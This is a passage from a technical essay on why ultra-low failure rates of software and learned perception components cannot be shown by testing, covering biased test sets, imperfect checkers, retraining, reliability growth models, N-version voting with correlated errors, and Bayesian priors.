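In their example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, and the rarest class, at 0.2% of demands, gets six of them. If the shares are right, the bound is 10^-3. If the rarest class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound is 51 times higher by the formula and 40 times higher by an exact calculation. With only 300 more tests of that class, an error of this size in any class's share raises the bound to at most 2.3 times its original value. Adding 300 tests of every class restores the original bound.

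The remedy works because engineers can list the events that should shut down a reactor, but nobody has a comparable list of what a camera may see on a road. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose estimating how often different regions of the input space occur and weighting the network's misclassifications accordingly. They also check how the network behaves on small variations of known inputs. This can make better use of the available images, but the weights depend on an estimate of the operational profile, which is likely to omit situations that nobody has recorded.

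### Can there ever be enough images?

Most image collections are not random samples, and Goldman and Tsotsos argue that adding more images can't make up for this. If N possible images exist and the test set contains n of them, the mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[r²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where r is the correlation between an image being chosen and the model getting it right, and σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy across all images. The sample itself can't reveal r. If r is as large as mathematically possible, n drops out of the formula and extra images gain nothing.

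They then work through a milder case in which r² is 0.01, which they call relatively small, σ² is 1/4, and the test set contains half of all possible images. The measured accuracy is then typically off by up to five percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images. If 10^20 images are possible, this test set contains 5×10^19 of them.

The number is enormous because of the choice of r. For a model with a 1% error rate and a test set containing half of all images, a correlation of 0.1 is an extreme bias, because it means the test set includes practically all of the model's failures or practically none. With much lower error rates, a correlation of 0.1 is impossible. The value of 1/4 for σ² is also correct only for a model that is right half the time.

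If collectors are instead half as likely to pick an image on which the model fails as one on which it succeeds, the measured error rate is about half the true rate, whether 10^20 or 10^400 images are possible. A test twice as long compensates for this bias. The number of possible images hardly matters for a random sample, which Goldman and Tsotsos accept as sound.

Their argument does hold in a narrower form. Nobody knows whether bias in the test pictures makes the measured error rate wrong by a factor of two or a thousand, and collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't change that factor. No factor is large enough to account for situations that never make it into any collection. They cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten. A bias factor of ten may be tolerable when the requirement is one error in a hundred and the model makes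 one in ten thousand, but a required failure rate of 10^-9 per hour leaves no room for it. The same problem affects conventional software if testers choose the cases by category, though random inputs are often easier to generate for conventional software.

### Judging the answers

Each answer also needs checking. In a nuclear plant this is fairly simple, since every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. For a street scene, a person or another system has to establish where the pedestrians were. Butler and Finelli already warned that such checks often make testing an input take longer than processing it in normal use.

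A checker that misses one failure in ten at random makes the test only 11% longer. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the network is more dangerous. Developers might use a larger network to label the recordings, and if both networks had learned from similar pictures, both might miss a person lying on the road. Such failures would not be counted however long the test ran, so their rate could be anything.

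Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary software. Life testing with an imperfect checker can still bound the failure probability at very low values, but confidence in that bound may have an upper limit. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the checker can't recognise the relevant kind of failure at all, much of that doubt remains however long the software runs without a detected failure. They found that removing the limit requires very strong assumptions about the checker, which are unlikely to hold in practice.

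Berk et al. (2018) and *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) estimate the error rates of several sensors from the redundancy between them, without an independent record of what was on the road. This could save a great deal of labelling. But if all the sensors miss the same object, their outputs agree, so any such estimate depends partly on assumptions about how often they fail together.

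A checker's false alarms cause a different problem. With a limit of 10^-7 failures per hour and a network that processes ten images a second, the failure-free test at 95% confidence covers about 10^12 images. A checker that wrongly reports an error once in a million images would produce 1.1 million false alarms, while a system exactly at the limit would be expected to produce three real failures. Somebody has to review every alarm, because a single real failure means the system fails the test. At one minute each, the reviews would take 18,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and the reviewers must not dismiss a real failure by mistake.

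### Retraining

Testing has to start again after each retraining, because the retrained network is a new version. The same is true of any changed program, but developers retrain networks often, and an engineer who corrects one line of a conventional program can sometimes show which outputs the correction affects. A retrained network may make fewer errors overall and still fail on images that the old version handled correctly.

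If developers release a new version every month, each car can log only about 730 hours on a version before the next one replaces it. Showing that a version's failure rate is below 10^-7 per hour would then take about 41,000 cars driving day and night.

The old record is still worth something if there are good reasons to think that the new version is no worse. Regulators use such arguments. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much can be claimed. Let the old system's failure probability per demand be known exactly, p_A, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability c, the new system's failure probability is at most p_A. Otherwise it could be as high as 1. Before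 any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability is therefore at most

c × p_A + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident that retraining did not make it worse, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1%. That is a hundred times worse than the old system, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. To carry over a failure probability of around 10^-9, the assessor would have to put the chance that retraining made things worse at no more than about one in a billion. The formula is harsh because it assumes that a worse version fails on every demand, and such a network would be detected within minutes. Tests of the new version soon exclude the worst cases, but they take much longer to exclude a version that is only slightly too unreliable.

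Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's distribution of possible failure probabilities as the prior for a new system can be too optimistic, even though it may seem conservative to an assessor who is certain that the new system is better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure probability of one in a million or one in ten, and the new version improves the bad case to one in a thousand. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the old prior practically rules out the bad case and gives an expected failure probability of 10^-6. The correct figure is about 2.7×10^-4, because a system that fails once in a thousand demands has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The improvement made the bad case much harder to detect by testing.

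After retraining, developers can still run the new network on old video and count its errors, though the video shows only what happened while the old version was driving. Replay also means that developers test many versions on the same data.

### Testing many versions on the same data

If developers put 20 versions through a 95% test, each exactly at the failure limit, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

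1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

For 44 versions, the number of detectors in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, the probability that at least one passes by luck would be 90% if their results were independent. The real probability is lower because versions tested on the same images often make the same errors, so they tend to pass or fail together. Even so, a company that releases the one version that passed and reports 95% confidence is overstating its evidence.

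The correction is simple if the number of versions is fixed in advance. With 20 versions, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which doubles the length of the test. The correction works whether or not the versions' results are independent.

A test set loses its value as statistical evidence once developers use the errors it reveals to improve the next version. In the extreme case, a network could memorise the whole test set and pass with certainty while remaining unreliable on everything else. Goldman and Tsotsos cite evidence that classifiers trained on two standard image collections did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled in the same way. Reuse of the old test sets is one possible explanation, but the new images may have been somewhat harder. Programmers of conventional software also rerun old test cases after each correction, and those cases lose their statistical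 value for the same reason.

Statistical learning theory offers bounds on a network's error rate that hold for all possible settings of its weights at once, so developers can try as many versions as they like, but these bounds require an enormous amount of data. For a network with a VC dimension (a measure of how many different patterns it can fit) of 100,000, Delseny and colleagues need around 10^15 samples to guarantee that the error rate in use exceeds the training error rate by no more than about 10^-5. They mention tighter bounds for some cases, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA acknowledges that these bounds are typically too loose for large networks.

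*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* avoids sampling for a network that has to reproduce a set of lookup tables. The method runs the network on every point of a grid that covers its inputs, compares each answer with the tables and stores every deviation. Because it tests every point on the grid, there is no sample whose independence or representativeness could be questioned, and the check can be repeated if the network is retrained. It does not check whether the tables themselves are right. The method also requires few enough inputs to list, but Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that a colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels can take more than 10^6,000,000 different values.

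## Whether repairing faults or adding redundant channels avoids the problem

In a failure-free test, only the hours since the last change to the system count as evidence, and demonstrating an ultra-low failure rate takes far too many of them. Engineers have tried two ways to avoid this problem. One is to repair each fault that testing reveals and use the falling failure rate to predict the repaired program's reliability. The other is to build the system from several redundant channels, each only moderately reliable, and let the majority overrule a channel that goes wrong.

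### Extrapolating from repairs

A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to the times between failures recorded while developers test and repair a program. It estimates the failure rate after the latest repair, so developers do not have to restart testing from zero. Littlewood and Strigini consider these estimates often accurate if the reliability goal is modest and the test inputs match the operational profile.

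Butler and Finelli applied the method to an ultra-high reliability goal, using data from *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982), a Boeing study for NASA. Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on fresh random inputs and found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls almost linearly as the number of corrected faults rises. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking software, found roughly the same pattern.

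For the program called A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of repair to 0.00077 at the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted the line

ln p = 0.236 − 1.415n

where n is the number of the stage. Each repair therefore divides the failure probability by e^1.415, or about 4.1. Their target was the 2.8×10^-15 per input that their ten-hour mission requires at ten inputs a second. The line drops below the target after 23 repairs. But developers can't repair the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, and by then the program fails on only about one input in 10^14. The expected wait for that failure is 340,000 years.

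Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation for the other five programs in the experiment. They also tried a much easier case, a system that receives one input a minute, has a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, and runs a thousand times faster in testing than in use.

| Program | Each repair divides the failure probability by | Repairs needed at ten inputs a second | Wait for the last fault | Repairs needed at one input a minute | Wait for the last fault, with testing 1,000 times faster |
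|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 years | 17 | 42 years |
| B1 | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 years | 19 | 66 years |
| A2 | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 years | 13 | 31 years |
| B2 | 37 | 9 | 45,000 years | 7 | 19 years |
| A3 | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 years | 42 | 66 years |
| B3 | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 years | 19 | 32 years |

The waits are all long because, just before the last repair, the failure probability exceeds the target by no more than the factor in the second column. A program exactly at the target would fail once in 1.14 million years on average, so the wait for A1's last fault is at least about a quarter of that. Extrapolation removes the need for testing after the last repair, but testing is still needed to find the last fault.

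Even this saving depends on the line staying straight. A1's six points cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another eleven. The first two drops are the largest and account for most of the slope. A line through only the last four points falls by a factor of 1.5 per repair, so the program would need nearly 70 repairs instead of 23.

### Why later repairs gain so little

In one example, Littlewood and Strigini used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points in the testing of a command and control system. The table shows four of these estimates, in units of execution time.

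| Failures so far | Total time on test | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Time on test divided by mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the time on test grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is much less improvement for the time spent than in Butler and Finelli's example, where the total time on test on A1's fitted line is always about a third of the expected wait for the next failure. If the ratio of time on test to mean time to failure were 70, as at the end of the table, reaching a mean of 10^10 hours between failures would take about 80 million years of testing.

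The returns diminish because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Testing tends to reveal the frequent ones first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Adams published in 1984 on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Running such a system for 100 years would give a 2% chance of seeing any given one of these faults. Yet if its errors were dangerous, that one fault would cause 2.3×10^-8 failures per hour, 23 times the aviation limit.

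Repairs can also make a program worse. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on American defence systems, notes that software often does not improve steadily, because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini think this is unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, which is the test the growth model was supposed to shorten.

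### Retraining on recorded failures

Developers can come closest to repairing a learned component by collecting the inputs on which it failed, adding them to the training data and retraining. This differs from ordinary repair because a network has no separate faults that an engineer can remove one at a time, and retraining may fix a group of related errors at once. But developers still have to find the failures before they can train on them, and they find the common ones first.

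Suppose a fleet drives ten million hours with one version of a network, and the developers sort its dangerous failures into kinds, such as missed wheelchairs or misread hand signals. Suppose also that 20 of these kinds occurred exactly once. The kinds that haven't occurred yet should then cause about

20 / 10^7 = 2×10^-6 failures per hour

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If each kind of failure occurs at random at its own constant rate, the expected failure rate from unseen kinds equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of hours observed. In this example, the estimated failure rate from unseen kinds alone is 2,000 times the limit of 10^-9 per hour.

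Retraining on the recorded failures reduces this rate only if the network generalises from them to kinds of failure it has not met. Networks do generalise, so they may improve faster under repair than ordinary programs do. The argument is about how failures are found, so it cannot be used to predict how quickly the rate will fall. But if a failure happens once in a hundred million hours, developers get only about one example to train on in that time, and they would then have to show that retraining had not made the network worse elsewhere.

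### The arithmetic of voting

Redundancy works well against hardware failures. Three processors in separate boxes with separate power supplies rarely fail at the same time, and a voter can discard the output that differs from the other two. N-version programming applies redundancy to design faults. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. With learned components, developers can train several networks separately and combine their outputs.

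Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail on one execution in a million. Any one of them would fail about every 12 days. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3×10^-12

At 3,600 executions an hour, the system fails 1.08×10^-8 times per hour, or once in about 10,600 years. Each version must run three million times without failure, which takes about five weeks, to show at 95% confidence that it meets its limit. Three five-week tests would replace a single 32,000-year test.

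Without the assumption of independence, the same three tests barely constrain the system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli put the probability of a system failure in an hour anywhere from 0, if no two versions ever fail together, to about 10^-2, if the system fails whenever any version does. For majority voting, the upper end is half of that, because the system fails only when at least two versions fail. This is still 500,000 times the calculated figure and higher than the failure rate of a single version.

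Testers might therefore try to check independence directly. Butler and Finelli adapt an argument by Miller to show that this leads back to the original problem. Let E1, E2 and E3 be the events that the first, second and third versions fail on a given execution. Then

P(system fails) = P(E1 and E2) + P(E1 and E3) + P(E2 and E3) − 2P(E1 and E2 and E3)

Each pair can be split into two parts, for example

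P(E1 and E2) = P(E1)P(E2) + [P(E1 and E2) − P(E1)P(E2)]

Moderate testing of the single versions is enough to estimate the product of their failure probabilities. The bracketed term is zero if the versions fail independently, and otherwise it is the difference between how often they fail together and how often they would if independent. This term isn't multiplied by any small number, so it counts in full towards the system's failure probability. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so it can't be more reliable than its worst pair. To show that the system meets an ultra-low limit, testers would have to show that coincident failures are at least as rare, which takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli think there is only a remote chance that someone will find another way to write the formula that avoids this.

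In one of their examples, each version fails 10^-5 times per hour, and coincident failures occur 10^-7 times per hour. A test of 100 years would produce about 26 failures of single versions and, with a probability of 92%, no coincident failure. Testers might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a system failure rate of 3×10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. From 26 failures with no coincidence, they could conclude only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 11% of failures are shared with another version. If the versions failed independently, the share would be about one in 50,000.

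A more general model could include some dependence and predict coincident failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Butler and Finelli reply that researchers would have to check its predictions on many multi-version systems, each running for more than 100,000 years.

### Versions that fail on the same inputs

Coincident failures are easy to study when the programs are less reliable. The best-known experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and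 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more versions of the program failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software researcher's blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the expected number of joint failures if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence, which required an excess of 2.33 standard deviations. The actual excess was 100 standard deviations.

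Some programmers had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain them.

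Versions can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If version A fails on an input, Littlewood and Strigini explain, the input is probably a difficult one, and version B is more likely than usual to fail on it too. A model by Eckhardt and Lee makes this precise. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure probability of a single version. Two versions written separately fail together with probability

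E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in 100,000 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on it but never fails on the others. Each version's average failure probability is 10^-6, as in Butler and Finelli's calculation. But two versions fail together on one input in ten million, and the three-version system fails about once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,600 years.

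Knight and Leveson's counts show that N-version programming helps, and they did not conclude otherwise. A single version failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs. In the 2,925 possible groups of three, at least two members failed together on an average of 37 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, that average would have been about one. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of 19, compared with the factor of roughly 600 that independence would have allowed.

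In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

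Voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program. Without it, the average for a single program is 173. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed at most 419 times each, so nearly all of them must have failed close to 419 times to produce an average of 131. Voting thus removed the unusual errors but barely reduced the common one.

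Less careful selection of programs gives a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models solved 224 programming problems. About 66% of the pairs of solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than independence would predict, and this rose to 72% on extreme inputs. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected from independent failures. Programs could also fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because of the same mistaken shortcut.

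### Shared errors between networks

These experiments test programs, including some written by networks. For learned components, we also need to know whether the networks themselves make the same errors as one another. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five object detectors of different designs on the same 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting missed objects and false detections as errors.

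| Number of detectors | Share of detections that all of them got wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% |

If five detectors each made errors on a fifth of the objects, and those errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of the objects. But errors were dependent even between the first two detectors. Based on the published figures, both would have been wrong on at most 3.4% of detections if their errors had been independent, but both were wrong on 9.6%. Adding the second detector still halved the share of detections that no vote could correct, while adding the fifth reduced it by only about an eighth.

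An actual majority vote does worse than these figures suggest because it can also discard a correct answer that only a minority gave. On the usual accuracy score for detectors, which runs from 0 to 1, the best single detector scored 0.588. A majority vote scored 0.609 with four detectors and 0.559 with five. Nagao and Machida also tried one network with five cameras side by side. The five views still shared errors on 9.7% of detections, so using five cameras helped about as much as adding a second network. Networks of similar design tended to share more errors than networks of different designs.

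Other kinds of network show the same dependence. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several types of model, including image classifiers, and found that all the correlations between their errors were positive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

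It is less clear whether better networks will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where the stronger models had less in common with the others. There is some reason for pessimism, since the errors that remain after years of improvement are likely to be on inputs that are hard for every network. But the error rates in all of these studies are many orders of magnitude above 10^-9 per hour, so we cannot infer from them how strong the dependence is at that level.

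### What redundancy is still worth

Engineers can reduce dependence between channels by making them more different. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of systems made of several AI agents, giving one agent a different model lowered the association between failures in all six comparisons. Choosing a different vendor as well made no clear difference, although the study tried only one model of each kind. In a car, a camera and a radar have different weaknesses, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that using different sensor principles can reduce the influence of common factors, not eliminate it. Its example is a slippery road, which impairs steering and braking together.

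Dividing the safety target between the channels would save a great deal of testing. If a car must fail less than 10^-8 times per hour and has two independent channels, each channel needs a failure rate of only about 10^-4 per hour, which takes 30,000 failure-free hours to show. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows this division for automated driving only if an analysis shows that the channels share no failure modes, or if the statistical model accounts for the ones they share. Nobody can list all the ways in which two networks that detect pedestrians in the same street might both miss one.

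Redundancy is most useful where the system has a safe way to stop. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, which the crew could land without. Such a system does not have to identify which program is right. It fails dangerously only when both are wrong and the comparison does not reveal it. A car at speed on a motorway has no equally simple safe state, though a simple monitor running alongside the network may be able to stop it.

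If a system enters a safe state whenever its two channels disagree, the pair fails dangerously no more often than either channel alone. An assessor who has shown that one channel fails less than 10^-5 times per hour can therefore claim the same bound for the pair without assuming that the channels fail independently. The true rate is probably lower, perhaps much lower, but to claim 10^-9 per hour, the assessor would have to show that the second channel shares no more than one in 10,000 of the first channel's failures. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, the first two detectors shared about half of their errors.

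## Whether other evidence can supply the missing confidence

Besides the test record, assessors usually know who built a system and how earlier products built the same way turned out, and they sometimes have proofs that parts of the design are correct. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, so strong enough evidence of other kinds might make up for the missing test hours.

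### Starting from ignorance

In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor first spreads probability over the possible values of λ. This is the prior. The test result then changes the weight of each value according to how well it predicted that result. A system with failure rate λ has a chance e^(−λt₀) of running for t₀ hours without a failure, so after such a run

probability of λ ∝ prior probability of λ × e^(−λt₀)

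Littlewood and Strigini begin with an assessor who knows nothing about the program and treats every value of λ as equally likely. The probability density after the test is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This equals one half when t = t₀, so a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without one. Supporting a claim that its median life is 10^9 hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini's example fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours. Showing a 90% chance that the fleet never suffers the failure in question would require 900 million hours of failure-free testing.

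People can disagree about how to represent ignorance of the failure rate λ. A uniform prior, which treats all values of λ as equally likely, is pessimistic because it gives far more weight to high failure rates than to low ones. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, favours low rates and makes the median remaining life 3t₀ instead of t₀. A prior proportional to 1/λ favours low rates even more, but it is unusable when the test produces no failures, because the weights near zero add up to infinity. Littlewood and Strigini accept that their choice of the uniform prior is debatable, but reply that changing the prior would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. With the uniform prior, the probability that λ is below a limit λ₀ is 1 − e^(−λ₀t₀), which matches the answer from the classical failure-free test.

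An assessor who knows the developers would not start from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask what prior would justify claiming a median life of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. They use a family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b, for which the chance of surviving t hours is

(b / (b + t))^a before the test, and ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a after it

Setting a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 gives the required median. With those values, the test raised the chance of surviving a million hours only from 45.8% to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b adjusted to give the same median, the chance before the test would have been 49.9%. They conclude that anyone who believes a system is a million-hour system after such a short test must have believed it from the start.

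That claim is slightly too strong. The assessor in their example was 92% sure the program would pass, so passing could barely raise the assessor's confidence. In general, the chance of surviving another million hours after the test is the prior chance of surviving all 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of surviving the first 1,000. A more sceptical assessor, who gave the program a 50% chance of passing and a 25% chance of lasting a million hours, would also end at 50%. Passing can at most double this assessor's confidence. A short test is most persuasive to someone who thinks the program will either fail soon or almost never fail.

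### What could justify a strong prior

One source of prior confidence is the development method. Suppose that a method has produced n systems, that all of them met their ultra-high target, and that each new system has the same unknown chance p of doing so. If every value of p is equally likely at first, its expected value after n successes is

∫ p × p^n dp / ∫ p^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a method has succeeded on ten systems out of ten, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 would take 9,998 successes and no failures. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because new projects seldom repeat old ones. Successes are also hard to confirm, since an assessor can't count an earlier product as a success until it has run for something like a billion hours, and few products ever do.

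Experience with similar products has the same weakness, since the sample may be too small. The new product may also not belong with the old ones at all. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and if so, how similar. Nobody has a way to measure this similarity. Good records can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

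Mathematical proof looks more promising, because assessors don't need statistics for a program that provably meets its specification. But a proof can contain mistakes, whether a person or a program produced it, and an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong still knows nothing about the true failure rate. Better tools can reduce this problem. A proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A bridge builder covers such mismatches by making the beams thicker than the calculation requires, but software has no comparable margin. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem at the time.

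Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini still expect no dramatic improvement, because a few past successes support only a moderately strong prior, and a feasible test adds little confidence beyond that.

### Believing that there are no faults

Few experts can state a complete prior. They may be willing to say that they are 99% confident that the failure probability is below some limit, but not how their belief is spread on either side of it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, take such a partial statement and look for the worst prior consistent with it, a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

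The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant prompted the work of Bishop and colleagues. The original target for its software-based protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. In some of the discussion, people seemed to reason that if they were reasonably confident of 10^-4, they could claim 10^-3 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues found that, without any test results, this step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. In the worst case, a system that misses the stronger figure fails on every demand, so a 1% doubt alone contributes a failure probability of 1%.

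Testing quickly removes that extreme case. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the worst-case figure is 0.0105 before any tests and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. But the figure never falls below 0.0005, however many demands the system passes, because the worst-case prior puts the expert's full 99% confidence exactly at the stated limit.

To get below the limit, the expert needs some belief that the failure probability is exactly zero. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment, and considers this possible if the software is simple enough. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find a belief in perfection easier to defend than a belief in a tiny but non-zero failure rate. If a system has a simple function, a simple design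 and some formal verification, an expert can reasonably believe there is "a chance that they got it completely right". Someone who knows a system is too complex to be correct has much less reason to think it fails only once in a billion hours.

### How much testing the belief saves

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that λ is zero. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, may be spread over other failure rates in any way. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that the worst arrangement puts all of it on a single value, q. They count demands, but the calculation is the same for hours. After T failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is

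(1 − θ) q e^(−qT) / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−qT)) ≤ ((1 − θ) / θ) × q e^(−qT)

A program with a large q would probably have failed during the test, and one with a small q does little harm. The product q e^(−qT) is largest in between, at q = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). The expected failure rate is therefore at most

(1 − θ) / (θ e T)

With 90% confidence in a zero failure rate, this is about 0.04/T. With 99.99%, it is about 0.00004/T.

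The table gives the exact worst case, which is slightly below this bound at high confidence and about a quarter below it at 50% confidence. The last column uses the formula for development methods to give the number of earlier products, all known to be faultless, that would justify each prior.

| Prior confidence that λ = 0 | Expected failure rate after T failure-free hours | Test needed for an expected rate of 10^-9 per hour | Faultless earlier products needed |
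|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28/T | 2.8×10^8 hours (32,000 years) | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04/T | 4×10^7 hours (4,500 years) | 8 |
| 99% | 0.0037/T | 3.7×10^6 hours (420 years) | 98 |
| 99.99% | 0.000037/T | 3.7×10^4 hours (4.2 years) | 9,998 |

In the last row, a test that would otherwise take tens of thousands of years takes about four, which ten units could complete in five months. But the test contributes very little. In the worst case, a faulty program fails about once in 4.2 years and has a 37% chance of passing. A pass therefore lowers the probability that the program is faulty from one in 10,000 to about one in 27,000. The rest of the claim was in the prior before anyone switched the system on. (The zero in the first row also reveals how generous the formula for development methods is, since it gives a method with no record at all a 50% chance of producing a faultless program.)

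The method is conservative only about the part of the prior that the assessor did not specify. In the robot study, a simulated underwater vehicle had a true probability of catastrophic failure of 10^-5 each time it was in an unsafe state. The prior wrongly assigned 90% confidence to this probability being zero. After 49 simulated missions, the estimate was 3.2×10^-5, which was still conservative because it was above the true value. But by the formula, the estimate would drop below the true value after about 4,100 failure-free visits to the unsafe state, and the vehicle had a 96% chance of making that many visits without a catastrophic failure.

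The saving also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim as well as the evidence. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident of a zero failure rate and wants to be 95% confident that λ is at most 10^-9 per hour. The worst prior now places the remaining 10% of probability on a failure rate just above 10^-9, which testing can hardly detect. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years, compared with 342,000 years for the classical test.

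### What a faultless network would be

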